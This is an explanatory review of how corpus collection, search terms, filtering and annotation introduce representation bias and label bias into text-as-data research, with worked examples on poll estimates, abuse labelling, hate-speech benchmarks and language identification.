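# Representation bias and label bias in text-as-data research: how collection, pre-processing and annotation introduce them, and how to detect them

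## What the two biases are and where they enter a text pipeline

Text as data means analysing documents statistically, by counting, scaling, clustering or classifying them. Political scientists use it to estimate public opinion from social media posts, companies use it to track complaints in customer reviews, and public bodies use it to measure abuse on online platforms. The corpus is the set of documents they analyse. The target population is all the texts or people that the analysis should describe, and is usually wider than the corpus.

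Representation bias is a systematic difference between the corpus and the target population in who writes the texts or whom they are about. Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded labels and the concept they should record, and it is often larger for some groups than for others. A corpus can have either bias without the other, and collecting more text in the same way does not correct either one.

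### From posts to a percentage

Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of American voters approve of the president, and has social media posts but no money for a poll. This is the running example in *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue of errors in research on online behaviour. A pollster would ask people whether they approve of the way the president is handling the job, but the analyst has to infer the answer from posts that people wrote for other reasons.

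The first step is choosing a source. A corpus from Twitter (now X) can contain only voters who chose to register and to post about politics, plus bots and businesses. The platform also affects what people write, since someone with an unpopular view may keep quiet where readers can like a post but not mark it down. The next step is selecting posts, usually by search term. A search for "Trump" returns posts about Melania Trump and trump cards but misses people who write "the president" or "Donald". If those people are mostly young, the corpus loses young people as well as posts. Analysts can remove irrelevant posts later, as Sen and colleagues point out, but they can recover missed posts only by collecting again.

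Pre-processing consists of filtering and the steps that prepare text for counting. Filtering removes duplicates, spam and, often, accounts with no stated location. Some groups disclose their location less than others, so this last filter removes a larger share of their accounts. Software then turns each remaining post into features, the numbers that a statistical model can use. The simplest form is a document-term matrix, a table of counts with one row per document and one column per word or phrase. The post "good speech, good president" becomes a row with a 2 under "good" and a 1 under both "speech" and "president". The row doesn't record the word order or who wrote the post. Hovy and Prabhumoye (2021), in *Five sources of bias in natural language processing*, give the example "That was a sick performance!", which expresses approval from a teenager and disgust from an octogenarian but produces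 the same row in both cases.

The analyst also has to define the categories. The construct, or the concept being measured, is approval of the president's work, and the analyst must decide whether a post that praises the president's private life counts. Annotators, who can be people or language models, then label the posts using an annotation instrument, which consists of the instructions, screens, questions and answer options they see. In a large corpus, they label only a sample. A classifier, a model that learns from their labels, labels the rest and also learns their errors.

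The last step is the estimate, which is the number of approving posts divided by the total number of posts. Counting posts rather than voters is a choice, and the share of approving posts can differ from the share of approving voters because one voter may have written fifty posts and another only one.

### Noise, word vectors and harmful content

Not every wrong label is a sign of label bias. Label noise consists of errors that fall at random and favour no group or answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to tell the kinds of error apart. In their model, the label that an annotator gives to a text on one occasion is a sum:

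label = true value of the text + difficulty of the text + habit of the annotator + passing noise

Passing noise makes the same person mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on one occasion and false on another. A habit is stable, so an annotator without medical knowledge may get a claim about vitamin D wrong every time. Difficulty is a property of the text, and a difficult text can mislead everyone who reads it.

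Averaging labels over many annotators removes random errors. It also removes the effects of individual annotators' habits if those habits skew the labels in different directions. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, compare these effects to the small effects that interviewers have on survey answers, which cancel out across many interviewers but can distort a survey that uses only a few. Averaging does not remove an error that all the annotators share. If the texts that mislead everyone come mostly from one group of writers, the result is label bias, and a larger team of similar people will reproduce it.

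Annotators can disagree without either being wrong. One trained annotator may tag "social" in "social media" as an adjective and another as part of a compound noun, and Hovy and Prabhumoye regard both as valid. Offensiveness and hate may have no single true value, so Chew and colleagues also fit a version of their model in which each annotator has their own true value. In such tasks, it makes sense to speak of label bias only after someone has defined the label, including to whom the text is offensive and by what standard.

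The term "representation bias" is also used for stereotypes in word vectors, which are a different problem from a skewed corpus. Many systems represent words as vectors, lists of numbers that a model derives from large text collections so that words in similar contexts get similar numbers. These vectors also encode stereotypes, such as a link between doctors and male pronouns. *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (2023) uses "representation bias" for such stereotypes, and Kumar, Aravindan and Chakravarthi (2021), in *An Overview of Fairness in Data*, list studies of word vectors under the same heading. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, call the stereotypes semantic bias and explain that the relevant population is words in contexts, not necessarily people. Even if women wrote half of the training text, the vectors could still link nursing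 to women because of how everybody writes about nurses.

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) classify stereotyped word vectors as historical bias, which can arise even from perfectly sampled and measured data because the world is or was unequal. Harmful content can likewise appear in data without representation or label bias. For example, a corpus full of slurs can be a faithful sample of a hateful forum, with every label correct. Deleting the slurs would introduce representation bias into a study of abuse on that forum. Whether the corpus should be used to train a chatbot is a separate question.

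### Two meanings of "representative"

An invented example gives the size of the effect when a group's share of the corpus is wrong. Suppose 40% of group A and 70% of group B support a policy, and B makes up 20% of the target population. True support is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46%. Now suppose that the search terms suit A better and B ends up with 10% of the corpus. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 43%. The difference follows a simple rule:

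shift in the estimate = change in B's share × (support in B − support in A)

Here the shift is −0.10 × 30, or −3 percentage points. If the two groups hold the same view, the shift is zero however badly the corpus under-represents B, so the same collection can work well for one question and badly for another. By the same rule, under-representing B can move this estimate by at most 6 points, which happens when the corpus leaves B out altogether.

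The rule assumes that the B texts in the corpus are typical of B, but they may not be. If B makes up the correct 20% of the corpus but its texts come from members among whom support is only 60%, the estimate is 44%, and checking group shares would not reveal the error.

Collecting more texts from the skewed source does not correct the bias either. With 1,000 randomly drawn texts, the 95% confidence interval around 43% runs from about 40% to 46% and barely includes the true value. With a million texts, the interval narrows to between 42.9% and 43.1% and excludes the true value.

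"Representative" here means that the corpus matches the target population, but the word has other meanings. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the idea of a match to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who in the 1890s promised an "approximate miniature" of the population. They also find the word used for typical cases, coverage and inclusiveness. In machine learning it often implies equal shares for every group. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, attribute the difference to the purpose of the data. A survey estimates a quantity in a population, so each group should appear at its true frequency. A model has to learn a rule that works for everyone, so it needs plenty of examples from each group, including the rare ones.

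Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Representation Bias in Data* that matching each group's share of the population is not enough. If pregnant people are 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, a model has few examples of them to learn from, even if the sample is perfectly random. Similarly, in a corpus of 10,000 posts that matches the population, a group with a 1% share contributes 100 posts, enough to estimate its support for a policy to within about 10 percentage points either way. With 5,000 posts from that group, the margin is about 1.4 points.

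Equal shares can distort an overall estimate, however. In the policy example, a corpus with half its texts from each group gives 55%, which is 9 points too high and a larger error than under-representing B produced. An analyst who knows the true shares can weight the groups to recover the correct figure of 46%. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work made this approach respectable in statistics. According to Chasalow and Levy, Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method rather than the sample, so a deliberately unbalanced sample could qualify if the statistician knew each unit's chance of selection. Analysts of online text seldom know those chances, because most of them work with what Shahbazi and colleagues call "found data", which somebody else collected for another purpose.

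Whether a corpus is biased therefore depends on the target. Suresh and Guttag count the 5% group as a case of representation bias even under perfect sampling. For someone who wants a national average, the same sample is unbiased but has little data on that group. Shah and colleagues handle this by defining every bias as a departure from an "ideal distribution" that the researcher has to name for each application. They concede that this can be hard because the actual distribution may be unavailable or people may disagree about the ideal.

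### How labels can create a gap between groups

In a second invented example, the corpus matches the target population exactly, but the labels are biased. In each group, 10% of the texts are abusive, and annotators correctly label 80% of those as abusive (their recall). The share of harmless texts they wrongly label as abusive (their false positive rate) is 5% for A and 15% for B, perhaps because they mistake B's slang for insults.

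| Per 1,000 texts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive texts | 100 | 100 |
| Abusive texts labelled abusive | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless texts | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless texts labelled abusive | 45 | 135 |
| All texts labelled abusive | 125 (12.5%) | 215 (21.5%) |

Measured abuse is 9 points higher in B, although the true rates are equal. The false gap comes entirely from harmless texts, and equals the difference in false positive rates (10 points) times the share of texts that are harmless (90%). The rarer the abuse, the more harmless texts there are to mislabel. An analyst who knows each group's error rates can correct the distortion, but one who checks only overall accuracy may miss it, because about 92% of all labels are correct when B makes up 20% of the corpus.

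The Alan Turing Institute's *Project Design and Pre-processing Biases*, a guide for people who plan data projects, defines label bias as the risk that a label "may not mean the same thing for all data subjects". The example fits this definition closely, because 64% of the texts from A labelled "abusive" are actually abusive (80 out of 125), compared with 37% of those from B (80 out of 215).

The two biases can also combine. True abuse is 10% in every group, so with accurate labels the mix of groups would not affect the measured rate. With biased labels, measured abuse falls from 14.3% to 13.4% when B's share of the corpus falls from 20% to 10%, because the shift rule applies to a gap between groups that the labelling errors created. Restoring B's share returns the measured rate to 14.3%, which is further from the true 10%.

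Random errors behave differently from systematic ones, but they are not always harmless. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an early version of their paper, write that with enough data, a model trained on measurements with purely random errors converges on what it would have learned from correct ones. That holds for ratings on a scale, where errors up and down average out, but not for yes-or-no labels on something rare. If annotators flip 5% of all labels at random, a true abuse rate of 10% becomes a labelled rate of 14%, because there are nine times as many harmless texts to flip. If two groups both have a true rate of 10%, both move to 14% and no false gap appears. But a real gap would shrink, as true rates of 10% and 30% would become 14% and 32%. Chew and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gruber and co-authors that also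 found bias in models trained on labels with unsystematic errors.

Recall and false positive rates require reference labels, which are carefully made labels used to check the others. Reference labels can be biased too. Many projects have none and instead report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label. Raw agreement can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the others, so researchers usually correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each call 10% of texts abusive and agree on 90% of all texts, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but works with any number of annotators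 and allows missing labels. Both statistics measure consistency, so they are weak tests of bias. Two annotators who misread the same 135 harmless texts from B and overlook the same 20 abusive ones would score a perfect 1. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also distinguishes consistency from correctness for language models that judge text. Its error model covers their reliability, but checking their correctness requires outside reference data.

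### How researchers classify the sources of error

Three classifications of bias are in common use. Suresh and Guttag follow a machine learning system from data collection to deployment and find seven sources of harm. Shah and colleagues name four origins of bias in language systems and separate them from two observable effects, outcome disparity and error disparity. An outcome disparity occurs when the results depart from the ideal distribution, like the 12.5% and 21.5% in the abuse example. An error disparity occurs when the size of the errors differs between groups, like the false positive rates of 5% and 15%. Hovy and Prabhumoye keep a similar list and add research design, meaning how researchers frame their questions. Survey researchers have a fourth, older scheme called total survey error.

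| Where the error enters | Suresh and Guttag | Shah and colleagues | Hovy and Prabhumoye | Total survey error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the corpus | Representation bias | Selection bias | Data | Coverage, sampling, nonresponse and adjustment error |
| Labels and concepts | Measurement bias | Label bias | Annotation | Validity, response error, processing error |
| Associations in word vectors | Historical bias | Semantic bias | Input representations | None |
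| Building and using the model | Aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias | Overamplification | Models | None |
| Framing of the research | None | None | Research design | None |

The matches are approximate. Measurement bias covers features as well as labels, and Hovy and Prabhumoye count bored annotators' slips as label bias, where others would call them noise. All the schemes still separate the make-up of the data from its measurement, because problems with each need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag describe a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women and improves when she adds records of more women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model that underrates women, but it fails because the labels, in the new records as in the old, are ratings by people who underrated women. Better labels, however, would not make up for people missing from the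 sample.

Survey researchers arrived at this division by tracing errors in a percentage back to their possible sources. Sen and colleagues adopt the version by Robert Groves and co-authors (2009), which separates errors of representation from errors of measurement. Representation errors occur when people are missing from the list that supplies the sample (coverage error), the draw misses some of those on the list (sampling error), some refuse to answer (nonresponse error), or the weights meant to compensate are wrong (adjustment error). Measurement errors occur when a question fails to capture the concept (validity), respondents forget or lie (response error), or staff code the answers badly (processing error). Error here means any departure from the true value, and bias means the systematic part of it.

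The same framework applies to labelling. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter carry the measurement arm over directly, asking whether the label is correct, whether it reflects the concept, and whether annotators influence it as interviewers influence survey answers. The representation arm covers two samples, because a labelling project samples both texts and annotators. If annotators' traits correlate with the labels they choose, a different pool of annotators would have produced different labels. An unrepresentative pool is a representation problem in the survey sense, but its effect on the dataset is label bias, because the texts in the corpus don't change.

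The analogy has limits. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that a survey measures what share of a population holds a view, whereas labelling usually aims to learn patterns that predict labels for unseen texts. Few projects collect enough labels on any single post to estimate what the public thinks of it. Eckman and colleagues argue that the dataset as a whole needs to reflect the public's views, and that it matters less whether the labels on each post do.

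The two arms, measurement and representation, sometimes share a cause. According to Sen and colleagues, a single search term can introduce an error on each. A search for "Trump" may return posts that carry no information about approval of the president, which is a measurement error, and it misses people who use other words, which is a representation error. Both errors occur before annotation begins.

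## Choosing sources, search terms and the texts to be labelled

Before they clean or count anything, analysts choose where to collect texts, which search terms to use, and which results to label. Errors in each choice carry over to the next, because annotators can label only the posts that the search returned, and the search can return only what people wrote on the chosen platform and left online.

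### Who writes, how often, and what stays online

A platform's users differ from the general population, and those who post often differ from the rest. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a record of all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, which held about 375 million tweets by 40 million users, or more than nine per user. Someone who tweets daily is certain to appear in a one-day record, but someone who tweets once a month has roughly a 1 in 30 chance. A longer collection period brings in more of the occasional posters but does not reduce the frequent posters' share of the text. To reduce that share, the analyst has to cap the number of posts per account or average within accounts first. People who only read others' posts never appear in the data. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk in which Katrin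 Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that research on large platforms tends to cover "a highly active and visible subset" of users.

A newspaper archive contains only the titles that a library kept and later digitised, and it covers the people reporters chose to write about. Residents of a poor district may appear often in crime reports but rarely have letters published. A corpus can therefore over-represent a group as a subject while including little of its own writing.

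The later posts are collected, the more of them will already have been deleted. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are abusive, the platform removes 60% of those within a month, and users delete 5% of the rest. An analyst who collects the posts immediately measures 2% abuse, while one who waits a month measures 0.85% (80 of 9,390). The dataset behind HateDay captured tweets ten minutes after posting, and Tonneau and colleagues still call their rates of hate speech a lower bound. Public collections exclude private messages and posts from private accounts, regardless of timing.

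Studies that need users' locations have often relied on geotagged posts, which include coordinates from the writer's device. Only about 1–2% of tweets were geotagged, and they came from people who had chosen to share their position. Researchers can instead infer location from what users write in their profiles. Tonneau and colleagues did this for India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, and accept that some posts in each country's sample come from elsewhere.

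### Sampled feeds and access to data

For years, many researchers collected tweets through Twitter's free streaming API, which let software request tweets as they appeared. It delivered at most 1% of all tweets at any moment, and the full feed was expensive. Fred Morstatter, Jürgen Pfeffer and co-authors compared the two in *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (2013), using 28 days of tweets about Syria. The free feed returned about 40% of the matching tweets, and less when more people were tweeting about the subject. It also ranked the most common hashtags less accurately than random samples of the full feed did. Yet it contained about 90% of the geotagged tweets, so coverage depended on the kind of tweet.

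Researchers can no longer make that comparison. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to give researchers data. The European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of these platforms in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Researchers apply to the platform for public data and to a national regulator for non-public data. By mid-September 2026, regulators had approved no requests for non-public data, according to Bruns's notes, and platforms still disputed which data count as public.

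The Commission has also enforced the rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the company's terms forbid scraping, the automated collection of public pages (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had 90 working days to fix its failings on researcher access (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). In September 2026, an expert taskforce in Britain recommended clearer legal guidance on scraping, standard procedures for people who donate their own data, and an independent body with legal powers to arrange access (Gardener 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

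Each way of obtaining data covers different people. Scraping collects only public posts, and data donation includes only people who volunteer. The EU right to data access covers only the largest platforms, and only research into systemic risks such as illegal content or harm to elections. Two corpora from the same platform and month can therefore represent different populations if the researchers obtained them in different ways.

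### How search terms select people

King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (2017), tested how consistently people choose search terms and found that no two people produced the same list. They asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective American college, for words that would pick out the posts about Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". Participants could look at a sample of the tweets. The median list had eight words. Together the lists contained 149 different words, 66% of which appeared on only one list. When the task was to find tweets about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, 59% of the words appeared on only one list.

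King and colleagues then searched for tweets using each of the Boston lists and scored the tone of the results, adding one point for each positive word and subtracting one for each negative word. The average score per tweet ranged from strongly negative to fairly positive, depending on the list. Some lists mostly returned tweets about the attack and others returned expressions of community spirit, so two researchers with the same question and the same collection of tweets could have published opposite findings.

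Almost all the words are recognisably relevant once someone else has suggested them, so the participants did not lack knowledge. King and colleagues cite psychological research showing that a few words from a set make it harder to recall the others, although people recognise those others on sight.

A search is sure to avoid bias only if matching the search terms is independent of what the analyst wants to measure. This is seldom true in politics, because people choose words to make a point. Supporters of same-sex marriage often write "marriage equality", so a search for "gay marriage" misses many of them. Vocabulary also changes during an event. After the Boston bombings, people in the city moved from #BostonBombings to #BostonStrong while outsiders wrote #PrayForBoston, so anyone who kept following only the first hashtag lost track of both groups. Censorship has a similar effect. When Chinese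 sites blocked the name of the artist Ai Weiwei, users wrote "AWW" or the Chinese word for "love", which sounds like "Ai".

The effect on group shares is easy to calculate. Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 relevant posts, and the search returns 60% of A's and 30% of B's. The corpus then has 600 relevant posts from A and 300 from B, so B's share is a third instead of half. In general:

B's share = (B's relevant posts × recall for B) / (A's relevant posts × recall for A + B's relevant posts × recall for B)

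When groups A and B have written equal numbers of relevant posts, each group's share of the corpus depends only on the ratio between the search terms' recall for A and for B. If better search terms raise recall from 60% to 90% for A and from 30% to 45% for B, the corpus grows by half, but B's posts still make up a third of it. If 40% of A's posts and 70% of B's support a policy, the true level of support is 55%, but both versions of the corpus give 50%.

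King and colleagues propose a method that lets the analyst recognize useful search terms in a list instead of having to recall them. The analyst starts with a small reference set of posts that are clearly on the topic and a large search set that may contain more. Software trains several classifiers to tell the two sets apart, then selects the posts in the search set that the classifiers misclassify as reference posts. These are probably on the topic too. The software ranks the words that best separate them from the rest, and the analyst picks useful ones, adds them to the query and repeats the process.

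King and colleagues tested the method on the Boston tweets after removing the words "boston" and "#bostonbombings". The 25 top-ranked words included "prayforboston", "fbi" and "victim". The matching list for unrelated tweets contained many sporting words but also "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, so the analyst still has to use judgement. The method also depends on the reference set, because the classifiers may miss posts from a group that discusses the topic in entirely different words from the reference posts.

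### Topics and authors in abuse datasets

Search terms can also produce a dataset dominated by a few topics and a few users. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets for training software to detect abuse. None was a purely random sample, which would have contained very little abuse. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy built the most widely used of the six in 2016 from tweets matching 17 query words. One account wrote 99% of its racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of its sexist ones. Many of the tweets were about whether women should be football commentators, so the words most strongly associated with the abusive label included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter dataset that was closer to a random sample, most of the words with the strongest association were swear words or insults.

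A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data learned to treat a tweet's topic as a sign of abuse. Wiegand and colleagues ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive.

The classifier's score on its own dataset did not reveal this. Its F1 was 80.5 out of 100. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really have the property, and is high only if both are high. Removing 25 topic words such as "football" lowered the score to 74.7, and on the other five datasets the classifier scored between 53.0 and 61.7. Classifiers trained on datasets closer to random samples transferred much better. One trained on Wikipedia comments scored 88.2 on its own data and 85.8 on tweets from the near-random dataset.

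Since the six datasets come from different sites, this comparison mixes the effect of sampling with that of the source. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the two by drawing both random and topic-word samples of 20,000 posts from each of two collections. For abusive posts in Wikipedia discussions, F1 was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-word samples. In comments from the platform Civil Comments, it was 33.7 and 28.9, a small difference given that random samples from that collection differed from one another by about three points. With random samples, F1 differed by over 30 points between the two collections, more than either sampling effect. But the collections were labelled in different projects, so differences in the text may not explain the whole gap.

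### Estimating what a search missed

To measure a search's recall, an analyst has to look at texts the search did not return. Annotators label the returned texts and a random sample of the rest, and the analyst scales up the number of relevant texts in the sample to estimate how many the search missed.

In the example of groups A and B, suppose the platform holds 200,000 posts and the search matches 1,500 of them, including 600 relevant posts by A and 300 by B. Annotators label a sample of 5,000 of the 198,500 unmatched posts and find 10 relevant posts by A and 18 by B. Each sampled post represents 39.7 unmatched posts, so the search missed about 397 relevant posts by A and 715 by B. Estimated recall is 600 / 997, or 60%, for A and 300 / 1,015, or 30%, for B.

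These estimates rest on only 28 relevant posts. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 45% to 76% for A and from 21% to 41% for B, so the analyst can conclude that the search favours A but not by how much. Halving their width would take about 20,000 labels. If relevant posts were ten times rarer, labelling 5,000 posts would find about three. The analyst also needs to know which group wrote each post and needs access to posts the search did not match, which a search tool alone does not provide.

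Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, looked for hateful tweets that a list of hateful words would miss. For every 100 hateful tweets in their dataset that contained a listed word, about 15 others contained none. The true ratio is probably higher, because they found the tweets with models trained on older datasets, most of which other researchers had collected by keyword.

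### Selecting texts for labelling

A corpus usually contains more texts than annotators can label. The best way to choose among them depends on whether the labels will be used to estimate a rate or to train a classifier.

| Method | Texts selected | For estimating a rate | For training a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any text, with equal chances | Suitable | Wasteful if the category is rare |
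| Stratified | A set number from each part of the corpus | Suitable, if each part is weighted by its size | Suitable |
| Pooled | A random draw from texts that at least one of several models scores above a threshold | Unsuitable, because other texts have no chance of selection | Suitable, but limited by what the models already recognise |
| Uncertainty-based | Texts that the current model finds hardest to classify | Unsuitable | Suitable, but can start slowly if the category is rare |

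Stratified selection can help analysts both find rare cases and estimate how common they are. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are abusive, and a rough classifier ranks 700 of those among its top 5,000. In a random sample of 2,000 posts, annotators would find about 20 abusive ones, giving an estimated rate of 1%, give or take 0.44 percentage points. If the analyst instead randomly selects 1,000 posts from the top 5,000 and 1,000 from the rest, annotators would find about 143. The raw share of 7% is too high, but weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 1%, give or take 0.35 points.

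Rahman and colleagues used pooling to choose tweets for labelling. They trained five kinds of model on five earlier datasets, applied them to a large random collection of tweets, and pooled every tweet that any model scored above a threshold. They drew 4,999 tweets at random from this pool because the top-ranked tweets contained less varied forms of hate. After quality checks, 14.1% of the labelled tweets were hateful, compared with less than 3% on Twitter as a whole. The 14.1% depends on the threshold and the models, so it does not measure how common hate speech is.

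Rahman and colleagues also simulated active learning, in which a model selects texts for annotators, is retrained on the new labels and selects again. Starting from ten labelled tweets, they compared selecting the tweets for which the model's predictions were least certain with selecting those it rated most likely to be hateful. The second approach worked better, especially early on, because it gave the model more examples of the rare category. Active learning found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labels. They ran the simulation only within the pooled set. They expect better results on a full collection but did not test that.

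Survey researchers also fix their sample size in advance, whereas in active learning, as Eckman and colleagues note, labelling stops when accuracy levels off or the budget runs out. Overall accuracy can level off before a model has learned to classify texts from a small group, so an analyst who uses this stopping rule should also track accuracy by group.

### Benchmark scores and random samples

However the training texts are chosen, the test texts should be a random sample of the material the classifier will be used on. HateDay provides such a sample for Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, 240,000 in all, and three annotators labelled each tweet. The average share of hateful tweets was 0.7%, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

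They then tested detectors that were publicly available as of August 2024 on these random tweets and on existing academic datasets. Average precision, which summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. It was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of test cases for known difficulties in detecting hate speech.

Part of this drop happens because hate speech is rare. If a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, 87% of the posts it flags will be hateful in a dataset where 30% of posts are hateful, but only 10% will be in a dataset where 0.7% are hateful. The detector is equally good at telling hateful posts from other posts in both datasets.

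The content of the academic datasets also contributed. They tend to cover political hate less, though it made up as much as 66% of the hateful tweets in the German sample. Across the 12 samples, detection was better where the groups targeted in academic datasets more closely matched those targeted in real tweets (correlation 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. The size of the 0.76 correlation is uncertain because there were only 12 samples, and the Kenyan one contained only 31 hateful tweets. Detectors also confused hate with ordinary insults and swearing, which were at least 2.5 times as common as hate in every sample.

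The two language models in the test were small even for 2024, with 8 billion parameters each, and newer ones may make fewer errors. But hateful tweets are so rare that many of the tweets flagged by even an accurate detector would be harmless. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of only 0.5% would flag 1.1% of all tweets, and 44% of the flagged tweets would be harmless.

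## Filtering the collected text

Analysts cannot read millions of documents, so they use automatic filters to delete unusable ones, such as spam and pages in the wrong language. A filter that removes a larger share of one group's texts than of another's changes the make-up of the corpus, just as a search with unequal recall does. Deleting very common or very rare words from the remaining texts is a separate step, part of converting text into features.

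Most measurements of this effect come from corpora that developers compile to train language models, usually from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Analysts apply many of the same filters to tweets and news articles.

Some filtering is unavoidable. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) lists privacy policies repeated from site to site, computer code, pornography and hate speech among the contents of the raw web. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a widely used collection, comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports 1.1 billion documents in the English part of that snapshot. Rules such as those on length, punctuation and placeholder text reduced them to 395 million, and a word blocklist reduced those to 365 million.

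### Language identification

A language identifier is a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is in each language it covers, often from short sequences of letters. The analyst keeps texts above a chosen probability, which was 0.99 for English in C4. Short texts give the classifier little evidence, and dialect spellings are rare in the edited writing developers mostly train it on.

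In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Blodgett and O'Connor tested four language identifiers on 20,000 American tweets from 2013. They did not know who the writers were, so they sorted the tweets with a dialect classifier they had built with Lisa Green for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). The classifier was trained on 59 million tweets to find which words are typical of neighbourhoods with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and it estimates how much of a new text fits each pattern. Half of the 20,000 tweets resembled African American English (AAE) and half were white-aligned.

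Nearly all the tweets were in English. Among those of five words or fewer, Twitter's identifier recognised 73.7% of the white-aligned tweets as English but only 54.0% of the AAE ones. An analyst who kept only tweets recognised as English would undercount opinions in short AAE tweets by 27% relative to white-aligned ones (1 − 54.0/73.7). In the full collection, 41.7% of the AAE tweets were that short. Among tweets of more than 15 words, every identifier's results for the two groups were within four percentage points of each other, and Twitter's did better on AAE. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Caricatures* that a common language filter still gave AAE web pages lower scores for English than white-aligned pages.

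Filters can also remove English written outside the main English-speaking countries. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creators, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. When they dropped the pages that the language identifier CLD2 scored lowest, they removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in English but full of local names and product names. Others mixed English with another language. The filter scored each page as a whole, but an analyst can keep the English parts by scoring paragraphs separately.

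*CHALIS* (2026) lists mistaking a smaller language for its more prominent relative among the most frequent errors in web corpora. It gives the example of "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) adds that very short texts and closely related varieties often have no single correct label. A language identifier that must choose one moves text from the smaller language's corpus into the larger one's.

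The labels a language identifier can assign also affect filtering. According to *OpenLID-v3* (2026), the identifier's previous version assigned every text to one of its 200 languages, even text in other languages or computer code. The new version merges eight Arabic dialects into a single label because the old one often confused them. Merging avoids these errors, but an analyst can no longer use the labels to check how much of each dialect a corpus contains. Better methods can reduce the confusion without merging labels. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports raising the average F1 across varieties in a dialect test from 0.53 to 0.72.

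Existing tests overestimate how accurately language identifiers classify web pages in many languages, according to *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026). Native speakers labelled web text in 109 language varieties, and the researchers used it to test eight identifiers. For many small languages, the only available training text is religious, and the identifier GlotLID tends to select religious text when it classifies web pages. The researchers used software to remove stray English lines from their test, but exempted Nigerian Pidgin, Shona and three other languages because the software wrongly flagged too many lines in those languages. They also used existing identifiers to find candidate pages, so the test lacks text that none of those identifiers recognises.

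In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) tested three language identifiers on 200 texts, 40 of them in Somali. The oldest, langdetect, did best. GlotLID missed 11 of the 40 Somali texts, and fastText missed 37. Dahir then ran GlotLID on more than a million documents that langdetect had accepted as Somali, and it labelled none as Maay Maay, a related language. Researchers cannot tell from the finished corpus whether Maay Maay is rare online, earlier filters removed it, or GlotLID failed to recognise it.

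### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter deletes every document that contains a listed word. C4's list includes slurs and words such as "porn" and "sex", and was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Long documents are more likely to be deleted because a single match is enough. The filter removed 8% of C4's documents but 21% of its text.

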